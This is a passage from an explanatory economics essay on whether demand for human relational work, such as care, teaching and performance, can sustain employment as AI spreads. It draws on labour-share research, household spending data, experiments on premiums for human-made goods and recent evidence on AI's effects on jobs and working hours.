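A closer test of Imas's idea is whether the extra money that rich people spend ends up with workers. *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2018) examines this by tracing each product back through its suppliers. The price of a restaurant meal, for example, pays the cook, the farmer, the lorry driver and the people who built the oven. The paper adds up the wages along each chain, using US government tables of what about 400 industries buy from one another. Trammell told Patel that, measured this way, about half of what Americans pay for computers and electronic products still goes to labour.

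Hubmer matched these wage shares to household spending from 1980 to 2015. Throughout the period, richer households spent a larger fraction of their budgets on products whose price went mostly to workers. Other things equal, economic growth should raise the labour share, because households spend a larger share of their budgets on these products as they get richer.

The American labour share nevertheless fell after about 1980. Hubmer attributes the fall to cheaper equipment. Equipment prices, adjusted for quality and measured relative to consumer goods, fell by about 3% a year until the early 1980s and by about 6% a year after that. Companies responded by replacing workers with machines, and labour's share fell most in the products that relied most on equipment. The shift in spending towards labour-intensive products was large enough to offset this before the early 1980s, but not afterwards.

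Some economists blame the fall in the labour share on companies with more market power charging higher prices and keeping more profit. Hubmer's estimate hardly changed when he accounted for this, because rising mark-ups only weakly predicted which products lost labour. The size of the effect is less certain. His main model produces a 5.3% fall in the labour share, but a version that matches actual investment more closely produces 3.7%.

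The two findings are compatible because one compares families and the other compares years. In any single year, what a rich family buys takes more labour to produce than what a poor family buys. Over time, companies use less labour to produce the things both families buy, so both amounts fall, but the rich family's stays higher.

Hubmer published the final version in *Econometrica* in 2023, and both sides cite his work. Imas takes it to show that tastes can pull towards labour while technology pulls the other way. Trammell, in his Forethought essay, stresses that technology had the stronger effect. Hubmer's model has a fixed list of 362 products, and Trammell adds an interpretation that Hubmer doesn't make, that each product is really a changing group in which new versions that need fewer workers replace old ones.

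Hubmer's measure also has a limit that matters for both of them, because labour-intensive products are not necessarily relational. He counts the wages of accountants, warehouse staff and machine operators whom customers never meet. A legal contract is labour-intensive because lawyers have had to write it, but many clients would be happy to get the same contract from a machine. The rich may therefore have bought a lot of labour between 1980 and 2015 without particularly wanting people to do the work.

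### What the top fifth buys

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026) has the newest household figures. In 2025 the fifth of American households with the highest incomes spent an average of $159,512 each, and the lowest fifth spent $37,935. The top fifth spent 4.2 times as much, although its income before tax was almost 16 times as high.

Imas gives a ratio of 4.3 for 2022 and says it is much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education, but doesn't say how much larger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2025) gives the totals for 2024, but its category figures cover only all households together, so comparisons between income groups have to rely on slightly older data. The education and grocery figures come from FRED's *Expenditures* series, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis takes from the same survey. The figures for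 all food come from the US Department of Agriculture, as reported in Agri Marketing's *Households That Earn Less Spend a Higher Share of Income on Food*.

| Category | Households compared | Ratio of spending on the category | Ratio of spending on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| All food, 2022 | Top fifth and bottom fifth | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Food at home, 2024 | Average household and bottom fifth | 1.6 | 2.2 |
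| Education, 2024 | Top fifth and next-richest fifth | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Food behaves like a necessity and education like a strong luxury. In 2024, the top fifth of households by income spent an average of $4,492 on education, compared with $1,353 for the next fifth, and accounted for about 57% of all household spending on it. Imas expects this pattern, but teaching may not be the reason for it. A family that pays for a selective college buys teachers' attention, but also a place that other families' children can't have. If admission were the main attraction, the family might pay just as much for a college with machine tutors. Part of the gap also reflects age, since high earners are often at the stage of life when their children go to college.

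As a rough estimate from the 2025 figures, the average household spent about $14,100, or 17% of its spending, directly on things that might involve human service. The total consists of $4,142 on eating out, $4,084 on entertainment, $2,034 on household operations such as childcare and cleaning, $1,583 on education, $1,260 on medical services and $986 on personal care.

The 17% overstates household spending on human service because entertainment includes televisions and restaurant bills cover ingredients and rent. It also leaves out most nursing and schooling, which insurers and taxpayers pay for. Housing alone took $27,790, about twice as much as the categories in the 17%. When Comin and colleagues separated housing from other services in their household data, spending on housing responded to income at least as strongly as spending on the rest. People who become richer may therefore spend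 much of the gain on a bigger home or a better location. Paying more for a good location buys scarce land rather than anyone's labour.

### The 50 million jobs

The nearly 50 million Americans whom Imas counts in relational sectors hold about three in ten of all jobs in the country.

Nobody knows how many of these jobs exist because buyers want a person. Imas told Patel that no data show which jobs are relational. He said researchers would need to survey people, offering them the same service either produced entirely by machines or with a human doing one part, and find out how much extra they would pay for the human.

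Imas adds up whole sectors to reach 50 million, so the total includes work in which personal contact is absent or may matter little. A hospital billing clerk never meets the patients, and few patients would notice if software took over. A porter does meet them, but most probably care only about getting to the scan quickly and comfortably. A nurse who sits with a frightened patient is doing what Imas describes, but also spends much of the shift on drug rounds and records. Hotels and restaurants also employ laundry and kitchen workers whom guests never see.

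Nobody has measured what fraction of the working hours in these sectors goes to the part that customers want from a person. If it were a fifth, to take an illustrative figure, that part would amount to 10 million full-time jobs, and machines could eventually do the rest. For all 50 million people to stay in full-time work, customers would have to want five times as many hours of human attention as they get now.

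Many patients would like a longer conversation with their doctor, and customers would have enough time for more service. If 50 million people each worked 35 hours a week and served one customer at a time, each American would receive about five hours of service a week. It is less clear whether people would want that much time with paid strangers, and would prefer it to whatever else they could buy.

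Growth in these sectors can't settle the question. An ageing population needs more nursing whether or not patients mind who provides it, so even a reliable official forecast of more nursing jobs would fit either view. Workers also move into sectors that machines can't enter because companies elsewhere need fewer of them. Governments and insurers pay for much of this work, so the number of teachers partly reflects decisions by voters and officials, and families may never choose between a cheap machine and an expensive teacher.

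Trammell prefers a much narrower test, the arts and recreation sector. By his figures, employees receive only about half the money in this sector, no more than in the economy as a whole. When people pay to see a human performer, much of their money may still go to the venue's owners. But the sector is a poor measure of demand for performers, since it includes casinos and golf courses, and it leaves out teaching and care. The right figure for relational work probably lies between Trammell's and Imas's, a range too wide to be much use for a forecast.

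Artisans are a better test in one respect, because their customers had a choice, and most chose the machine-made version. Imas attributes this to poverty, but most Americans are now far richer than the people who first gave up handmade chairs, and most still buy factory furniture. Trammell makes a similar point about theatre. A ticket for a play often costs more than one for a film, yet people spend more in total on films, so human performance can keep its higher price and still lose most of the market.

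### Whether today's rich are a guide

Trammell's main objection is that Imas uses "income elasticity" for two different things: how spending changes when a household gets richer while the same things are on sale, and how it changes when a whole society gets richer over a century and companies invent new things to sell. Household surveys measure the first. The strictest estimates by Comin and colleagues even remove, by design, anything that changed for all households from one quarter to the next, which would include the arrival of the smartphone. Their stable elasticities are therefore compatible with Trammell's forecast.

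Domestic service shows that spending differences between rich and poor households at one time may not predict what households buy as they grow richer. A century ago, a survey of household budgets would have found that richer families spent much more on maids. But as ordinary families' incomes rose, they bought washing machines and vacuum cleaners instead of hiring maids.

New uses can also raise spending on something that has become plentiful. Oil was once mainly a lamp fuel, but as Trammell points out, its share of the economy rose while production grew a thousandfold, because people found uses for it in cars, jet engines and plastics. Spending on computing at first fell as a share of the economy while the number of transistors grew enormously, according to work by the economist Chad Jones that Patel cited. AI has since given computing power a new use, and Patel noted that Nvidia's H100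 AI chip now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although better chips are now available.

Imas has replied to the objection about today's rich. He argues that medieval lords bought handmade things because there was nothing else to buy. Rich people today can choose from a huge range of machine-made goods, and they still spend more than others on human service. He thinks this makes today's rich a better guide than the lords were, and he expects many of the new goods to be relational themselves.

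Trammell thinks the rich of any period buy more human service because companies haven't yet invented the machine-made things the rich would prefer. The middle class of the future could therefore spend less on human service than today's billionaires do.

Imas's reply is right about the lords but doesn't fully answer this argument. Choosing a human over the machines of 2026 shows little about how people would choose when machines are much better. Rich families a century ago could also choose from many factory goods and still hired maids.

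Some evidence supports Imas's expectation about new goods. *Unequal gains from product innovations* (Jaravel, 2017) uses shifts in the age and income of the US population to show that when demand for a type of product rises, companies introduce more new products of that type. It also finds, in data going back to 1953, that the range of products grew faster for richer households. If rich people want more human service, companies have a reason to invent new kinds of it.

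The same paper contains a difficulty for Imas, who expects the things that richer people want to become relatively expensive because nobody can automate them. Jaravel found that prices rose more slowly for richer households than for poorer ones. Richer households buy much besides services, so human service may still have become more expensive. But so far companies seem to have found ways to lower the cost of much of what rich people buy.

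By the end of their exchange, the economists Imas and Trammell had moved closer. Imas accepted that he had overstated the difference between their questions, and that their real disagreement is over whether new goods will outweigh the shift towards human service. Trammell agreed that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, the relational share of spending may have risen a lot, even though the share going to performers has not.

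## Experiments and surveys: whether people will pay for a human

Spending records can't show whether a customer would have been just as happy with a machine. Experiments can give a better indication by offering people the same thing under two descriptions and comparing their bids. Imas ran some of these experiments, and his forecast relies on them.

### Wanting what others can't have

Imas ran the first set with Kristof Madarasz, and AI played no part in it. Imas and Madarasz, in *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, start from the idea that people enjoy owning something more when somebody else wants it and has to go without. In their model a buyer bids

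bid = v + α × max(w − v, 0)

where v is what the good is worth to the buyer when everyone can have it, w is what it is worth to the keenest person who can't, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the buyer enjoys coming out ahead. With α at 0.5, someone who values a T-shirt at $3 bids $5.50 if a person who values it at $8 has to go without. If the excluded person values it at only $2, the bid stays at $3.

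They tested this on 118 people at a university, in groups of four, six or eight. Each person had just earned $15 and could use it to bid for a T-shirt that the lab had made for its experiments. Everyone wrote down the most they would pay. The experimenter then drew a price at random and sold a shirt at that price to everyone who had bid at least that much, so nobody gained by bidding less than the shirt was worth to them. In some sessions the experimenter first rolled a die to bar part of the group from bidding. The median bid was $2.50 when everyone could take part and $5 when some people couldn't.

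Barring people might simply have made the shirt look rare, or made the remaining bidders feel lucky. To rule this out, Imas and Madarasz auctioned a single shirt to groups drawn from 274 people. Barring some people at random raised the average bid by 78 cents, although bidders with fewer rivals would normally bid less. The effect was much weaker when the experimenters barred those who had said they wanted the shirt least.

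In a third experiment, 446 people bid online for a print of a painting by one of the two researchers, and coin flips decided which of three strangers would lose the chance to buy one. Bidders who knew that the strangers wanted the print at least as much as they did raised their bids by 68 cents, from a base of $3.67, when all three strangers might lose out instead of one. There was no increase among bidders who knew that the strangers wanted it no more than they did. In the first group, 51% bid more as more strangers stood to lose out, 29% didn't change their bid and 20% bid less.

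A fourth experiment asked 100 people to bid for the print in two situations, one where anybody could buy it and one where a lottery would bar 40% of them. The median bid rose 50%, from $4 to $6, though Imas writes in his essay that willingness to pay "nearly doubles." Bids came close to doubling, from $5 to $9, only among the 53% of people who liked exclusion.

In these experiments, a rule about who could buy raised the bids, and nobody had to choose between a human and a machine. A company can apply such a rule to anything it sells. Imas and Madarasz mention the phone maker OnePlus, which let a random few on a long list of people who wanted its flagship phone buy it, and the rationing of Gmail invitations. If rich people want to own what others can't, factories can satisfy them by limiting production.

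So Imas also has to show that exclusivity adds more value to human work than to AI work, and his evidence is newer research with Graelin Mandel. He reports that people bid for physical art prints after reading descriptions that varied in how much AI had contributed. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to the value of an AI-made one. If the two prints were worth the same when many copies existed, the only human copy would be worth about 19% more than the only AI copy. Imas thinks buyers feel that AI could always make another copy, whatever the seller tells them. He doesn't say how many people took part or what they bid, so it is hard to know how reliable the 44% and 21% are.

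Exclusivity also explains the demand for some kinds of relational work better than others. Rich families compete for a famous surgeon or a place at a small school, and they may be paying partly because others can't get in. But a patient who wants a nurse at night doesn't want other patients to go without one. Imas extends his argument to nurses, childcare workers and clergy, and for them it has to rest on something else, such as warmth or trust.

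### The same work under two labels

If people value warmth or trust from a person, they should value the same words or pictures less when they think a machine produced them. The evidence for this is strong when researchers only ask for ratings. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who rated creative writing lower and found it less authentic if they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it. Several attempts to reduce the effect failed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people liked identical paintings less, and found them less beautiful, when the label said an AI had made them.

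People give up nothing when they rate a story, though, so ratings may exaggerate how much they care. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) also measured what people would give up to keep reading. Abel and Johnson had the AI model GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 participants read the same story, but half believed it was Brown's and half knew ChatGPT had written it. The story stopped at the point where the professor starts replying to a student who has used AI. Participants were then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend typing out text, to read the end.

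Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower. One standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one reader's score and the average. Yet both groups offered about 18 cents for the ending, differing by 0.2 cents, and were willing to work for almost exactly the same time. About 37% said they would pay more for a human author. Even among them, those who knew about the AI offered about as much as those who thought Brown had written the story.

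This counts against Imas's argument, though a little less than it seems to. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher typically offered 4.8 cents more, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings should lower offers by only about 1.3 cents, which the experiment was probably too small to detect. Abel and Johnson also asked people for offers halfway through the story, when they wanted to know what happened next. A label might matter more to somebody choosing a book in a shop. Still, any premium for human authorship of a story like this one is small.

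In music, the premium for human work seems to depend on the audience. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) varied whether a song was made by a human or an AI and whether listeners knew. On average, people said they were more likely to listen again to the AI songs than to the human ones. When they learned that a song came from an AI, they were less keen to hear it again and would pay less for it, mainly among pop listeners. In an earlier experiment with electronic dance music, the label made no difference. Pop fans often follow a singer's life as well as the songs, which may explain this difference, though the experiments didn't test it.

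According to Columbia Business School, people in a 2023 study valued human-made art more when they saw it beside art labelled as AI-made, but not when nobody mentioned AI. Human artists might therefore be able to charge more as AI art becomes common, as long as buyers can tell the two apart.

### When the machine is better, or nobody knows who made it

Experiments that change only the label leave out the differences between human and AI products, which matter a great deal in a market. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes this criticism of most earlier work, where every item usually came from a human. Such experiments can measure the effect of the word "AI", but not whether people would accept worse work to have a human do it.

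*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) separates the effect of an AI label from the effect of AI authorship. Its 500 participants rated advice written by a person or an AI and labelled correctly or incorrectly. Advice labelled as AI scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on emotional empathy, the sense that the adviser shares the other person's feelings. But advice actually written by an AI scored 0.68 standard deviations higher on motivational empathy, the apparent wish to help. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different kinds of empathy, but the AI's skill seems to have counted for more than the label.

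People can prefer a more skilful reply even when they know an AI wrote it. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, report four experiments in which 556 people rated replies to someone describing a personal experience. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and still preferred the AI's when they knew who had written what. The raters were outside judges, so the result may not hold for the person who needs the comfort.

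Without labels, human makers can lose their whole premium. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) finds that people who see unlabelled art tend to credit the pictures they like to humans, whoever made them, so an AI picture can get admiration meant for a person. Suspicion of AI authorship also hurts human makers. In an experiment described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, people read Airbnb profiles written by humans. Telling them that an AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought some of the profiles were by humans and some by AI. Amazon's bookshop also mixes human and AI work, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* studies reviews in which readers suspect AI authorship without a label. A human author may then lose readers because nobody can prove who wrote the book.

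Imas expects new jobs for "provenance certifiers", who would vouch that a person had been involved. Labelling laws could also provide some of this assurance, but Friedrichsen and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act doesn't require a label when a musician uses AI to write lyrics and keeps control of the whole song. A buyer who wants human work would need to know how much of it is human, which is much harder to certify than whether a person was involved.

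Evidence from real markets is mixed. Fortune (2026) describes CGTrader, a site with over two million 3D models for architects, game designers and video producers. It began accepting AI-made models about a year earlier and found that buyers still favoured human ones. But these buyers need models that work in their projects, so they may be paying for quality rather than for a human maker. By contrast, Stanford Graduate School of Business summarises research by Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam on another creative market, where sales rose after AI arrived and human creators lost ground.

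### Comfort from a machine

Emotional support should be the hardest case for machines, since much of what people want from it is another person's concern. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined themselves in a painful situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that really came from that source. The first three studies had 152 to 196 participants each, and a fourth used people's own troubles instead of imagined ones. People chose the human deck more often, but when they chose the AI, they rated its replies as better and felt more heard.

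That looks like a preference for humans that persists despite a difference in quality, which Imas's argument requires. But the cards were free, and a similar choice involving a live conversation had the opposite result.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026) asked people to recall a strong emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather talk about it with an AI chatbot or another participant. Across three studies with 1,951 participants, 63% to 76% chose the AI. Those who chose the AI expected a human to be slightly more supportive but much more judgmental. Those who chose a human didn't expect a human to judge them more harshly, and thought a human would give better advice. Shi and colleagues suspect that a conversation, unlike a single written reply, makes people worry about what a stranger will think of them. This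 fits Amodei's remark that many people find it easier to talk to an AI than to a therapist.

In two of the studies, Shi and colleagues then randomly assigned people to a five-minute text chat with a human or an AI, regardless of their choice. The AI got better ratings than the humans only from people who had asked for it, although a separate analysis found its messages equally empathetic whether or not people had asked for it. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

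Shi and colleagues stress how easily a short chat draws people towards AI, but their group sizes suggest that the chats with humans changed more minds. About 68% of the people who talked to the AI had asked for one at the start, and that share barely changed after the chat. Among people who talked to a human, the share choosing an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. People found strangers less judgmental than they had feared, so some of the demand for human company may be hidden because people are afraid to try it.

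Outside a laboratory, though, people have to find a kind stranger for themselves, while the AI is always available. Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. At the start, more of them had preferred a human for personal matters, perhaps because the question didn't say that the human would be a stranger. Many people would probably choose a close friend over an AI. But the workers in Imas's relational sector usually begin as strangers, and a new therapist has to overcome the same fear of judgement.

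Many people already use AI for emotional support. Shi and colleagues cite a survey in which about 25% of people said they had done so, and industry reports that put such conversations at roughly 3% of those with general-purpose AI models. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, where people talk to an artificial friend or partner, have tens of millions of monthly users. Those who rely on AI for support often have no person to turn to, so many of these conversations probably wouldn't happen without it, and perhaps few of them replace a paid human. AI could still affect later demand for therapists if people who would have looked for one get used to an app.

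### Human contact as a luxury

For her book *The Last Human Job*, Allison Pugh, a sociologist at Johns Hopkins University, interviewed and observed more than 100 people who do this work, including therapists, teachers, physicians and chaplains. She defines connective labour as the practice of "seeing the other and having the other feel seen" (quoted in Eisenberg, *Allison Pugh on the Bonds That Sustain Us*). Relational labour is broader and also includes performing a concert or sewing a suit by hand.

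Pugh describes three possible futures and likes none of them. In the first, machines handle the easy cases and pass the hard ones to people, as airlines already do on the telephone. In the second, bots serve poor people while wealthy people still get a human. In the third, machines do the thinking and humans do the feeling. She saw something close to this at a school in Silicon Valley, where some adults taught short lessons on particular concepts and others met each child once a week to talk. She expects poorer schools to save money by employing only the adults who talk with the children.

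Imas and Pugh both describe a future in which human service is a luxury. Imas sees that luxury as a source of jobs, while Pugh worries about the people who never get rich enough to buy it. If only the richest fifth could afford a human, there would also be less work. Imas's 50 million workers could give each American five hours of service a week, but to keep them all employed, each member of that fifth would have to buy 25 hours.

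Pugh also explains how human service can lose to machines even if the machines aren't very good. Employers script and hurry the work to save money, the relationship gets worse, and replacing the worker with software then seems a small loss. She cites a study of on-demand platforms where nurses compete by accepting lower wages and face penalties for staying after a shift to tell the next nurse about a patient. Pugh's evidence comes from workers and workplaces, so it can't show how much patients would pay for something better. But it suggests that whether people choose a human over a bot will depend on how much time the human has for them.

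### From a $4 print to a lifetime of spending

Laboratory bids are reasonable evidence of whether a preference exists, but poor evidence of how many jobs it could support. In all the exclusion experiments, people spent money the researchers had just given them on something they didn't need. We also don't know whether a twentieth exclusive print would please its owner as much as the first.

The larger problem is that the premiums found in experiments on T-shirts, stories and songs are far smaller than the price gap between a human and an AI could be. Suppose an hour with a therapist costs $100 and an hour with an AI costs $1. A patient willing to pay 44% extra for a human would pay $1.44. To keep seeing the therapist, the patient has to value each hour with the human at $99 more than an hour with the AI. For fifty sessions a year, that comes to about $5,000, or 6% of what the average American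 household spends.

A small premium can support a musician, because a million listeners can share the cost of one recording. Buyers can't share costs this widely for goods they value for being rare, because a good that a million people own isn't exclusive. A therapist's clients can't either, because a therapist serves one person at a time.

Experiments may also underestimate what people would pay. Abel and Johnson point out that their participants decided in private, whereas outside the experiment some people would pay more for human work to be seen doing so. Part of the value of a good teacher or doctor also comes from years of knowing the same person, which a stranger in a five-minute chat can't provide. If people mostly want that kind of relationship from human service, these experiments have hardly measured what they would pay for it.

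Researchers could come closer to answering Imas's question by letting patients choose between a human and an AI every week for a year, at prices that reflect each one's cost. The human would need to be a therapist or nurse with enough time to listen, because people who have only met hurried ones can't easily say what a better one would be worth to them.

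## What AI in use has done to jobs and hours so far

Companies have been choosing between paying people and paying for AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of company spending records, found that the businesses most exposed to AI spent about 3 cents on AI for each dollar of labour they replaced. The study covers only what individual firms replaced, so the economy as a whole could still need more workers, for example if demand for people who install and maintain AI grows faster than other work disappears.

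### The whole economy

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because the workforce shrank, by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026).

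Economists disagree about what these figures mean. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thinks employers have stopped adding jobs because nearly everyone who wants one already has one. The figures could also mean that discouraged people have given up looking. Very few people can have left the workforce because AI made them rich, since hourly pay rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%. Among the sectors that Imas calls relational, health care added 17,000 jobs and leisure and hospitality lost 31,000, but one month is too short to show a trend.

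The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, regularly compares AI use with employment. Its October 2026 analysis found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix of occupations had not clearly shifted as AI arrived, either. This kind of comparison should detect heavy losses across many occupations, but it could easily miss small losses in a few.

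Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs do find weaker job growth and higher unemployment in industries using more AI, with losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In June, Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month. That is less than 0.1% of American jobs over a year, so Yale's researchers could easily miss it in national figures. Only a quarter of American workplaces use AI, which may be one reason the effect is so small.

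Goldman also counts the layoffs that companies attribute to AI, which totalled 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. This count leaves out jobs lost when companies stop hiring or don't replace people who leave, and it may include cuts that had other causes. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps a similar monthly count, which fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. AI didn't get worse in that time, so the count probably depends heavily on a few large announcements and on how companies choose to explain them. Andy Challenger of the firm said in April that AI was replacing the money for these jobs, whether or not it was replacing the jobs. In other words, a company may dismiss people to pay for AI that can't yet do their work.

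For now, AI is also creating necessary work. Goldman estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Most of that work will end when the buildings are finished.

### Fewer openings for beginners

AI can reduce employment without anybody losing a job. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the United States would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, rather than 31.9 million, if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers think the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". They add that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed, and a trend line can't separate those causes from AI.

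*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare employment in occupations more exposed to AI, where it can do more of the work, with employment in less exposed ones. The study adjusted for anything that affected a company as a whole, so that job losses at a struggling firm wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment for experienced workers stayed stable.

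The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, with records up to June 2026, puts the gap for young workers at 19%. This figure compares employment in more and less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. If employment in less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, for example, a 19% gap would put employment in exposed ones at about 89. The gap arose mostly because companies hired fewer young people.

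Employment fell mainly where people use AI to do a task for them, and held steady or rose where they use it to help them do the task. This suggests AI is at least partly responsible, and the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology companies or account for interest rates and remote work. But the gap shrinks when they adjust for education, and part of it appeared before companies had tools like ChatGPT. They describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused, and they see no evidence of job losses across the whole economy.

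Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no similar damage in government survey data. They compared recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, and with unemployment among older graduates and young people without degrees. Unemployment among recent graduates hadn't risen significantly, even when they included people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed.

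Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a café job instead is missing from an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. *Tackling AI's Labor Paradox* (Daly, 2026) reports that Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, described this pattern in autumn 2026. In her account, new highly skilled jobs raise spending on services, which creates service jobs, but these pay badly, and young people who would once have gone into routine professional work end up "serving coffee at Starbucks".

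Georgieva's account resembles Imas's forecast, and both use Starbucks as an example. But a graduate who expected a career in accounting may see a café job as a loss. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. These are mostly relational jobs too, though under his plan they would depend on public decisions as well as on what rich customers want.

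Researchers also disagree about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies adjusted headcount rather than base salaries. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, found the opposite. They used usage records from Anthropic's AI model Claude to identify occupations where AI is already common. Real wage growth in those occupations was 6.7% lower than in others after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. They estimate a 24.3% decline for service workers, which is so large that other causes probably contributed.

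### Call centres

Call centre staff spend the whole day talking to people, but this human contact has not kept employment from falling. Worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

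The decline in call-centre employment began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, it had grown in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, but has since stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. This makes a general slump an unlikely explanation, but doesn't rule out changes specific to call centres, such as customers solving more problems on websites and apps.

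Most of the call-centre workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs didn't move to better ones. 10.8% went into technical support, software, data or "customer success" (helping clients get more out of a product), where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, and AI may threaten many of these too. So far, this doesn't fit Imas's forecast that workers will move towards jobs where people want a human. But he was unsure whether it would hold in poorer countries, and their residents haven't become rich enough to hire everyone who used to answer calls from abroad.

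Some countries are still adding jobs. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that outsourcing companies in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and that the industry is still growing. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports rapid growth in overseas call centres. The decline Revelio reports could still be right, because the Philippine figure includes IT and other office services, and because employers may be moving some calls from expensive countries to cheaper ones while automating other calls. A worldwide fall of 5.3% in almost three years is slow for a job that many people expected AI to destroy first.

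Call centres are a weak test of whether people want human service. The caller usually wants a refund or a working internet connection, and the agent often has to follow a script. The company pays for the call and chooses who answers, and it saves money by using a machine, so many callers might get a bot even if they would prefer a person. The chief executive of TaskUs, a large call-centre operator, expects AI agents to cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

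Much of Imas's relational sector has the same problem. A patient may want a nurse to ring after an operation, but the hospital decides whether a nurse or an AI makes the call. So customers' preferences can protect these jobs only if customers can switch to another provider, or if voters insist that humans do the work. Pugh's warning that employers make human work worse before they replace it fits call centres well.

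Work that depends on persuading people may be safer. Jason Furman, who led the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Obama, thinks about ten people with AI could do much of the analytical work of the council, which had a staff of roughly 35 in his time. He considers meetings, testimony and persuading people about policy harder to automate than analysis and writing. If he is right, the council would employ far fewer economists, and those who remained would spend more of their day exchanging opinions.

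### Whether people who use AI work less

When AI saves a worker two hours a day, the worker can go home early or do two more hours of work, or the employer can manage with fewer staff. Only the last can show up in employment figures. Researchers need to know how people spend their days to detect the other two.

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used the American Time Use Survey, in which people describe everything they did the previous day. Their sample has 124,385 people aged 16 to 65 from 2004 to 2023 and excludes the technology sector. The average person worked 35.2 hours a week, excluding commuting, and had 55.3 hours of leisure. Their broad definition of leisure includes any time beyond seven hours a day spent sleeping, eating and washing.

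The diaries don't record who used AI, so Jiang and colleagues estimated how exposed each occupation was. They had an OpenAI model rate, from 1 to 10, how closely each occupation's official list of tasks matched the summaries of about 9,000 influential AI patents. They then added up each occupation's scores for patents from the previous five years. Computer managers and operations analysts came near the top, and dancers, barbers and meat packers near the bottom. The model also classified whether each invention would help or replace workers in each occupation, and labelled 77% of the pairs "help" and 19% "replace".

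After ChatGPT appeared, people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer. The gap in weekly hours between occupations at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure grew by 3.75 hours. Over the whole two decades, with older kinds of AI, the same difference in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work. People mostly gave up leisure away from screens, such as relaxing, travelling and socialising. If AI was the cause, it reduced the time people spent on unpaid relational labour.

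Jiang and colleagues offer three explanations. AI can make an hour of work more productive and better paid, so an hour off costs more in lost earnings and people may choose to work more. Economists call this the substitution effect. AI also helps employers monitor staff. During the pandemic, hours rose more in the remote jobs that were most exposed to monitoring software. Finally, workers may not receive enough of the gains to afford more time off, so there is little of the income effect that Keynes relied on. Hours grew most where workers had little bargaining power, or where strong competition led firms to pass the gains on to customers.

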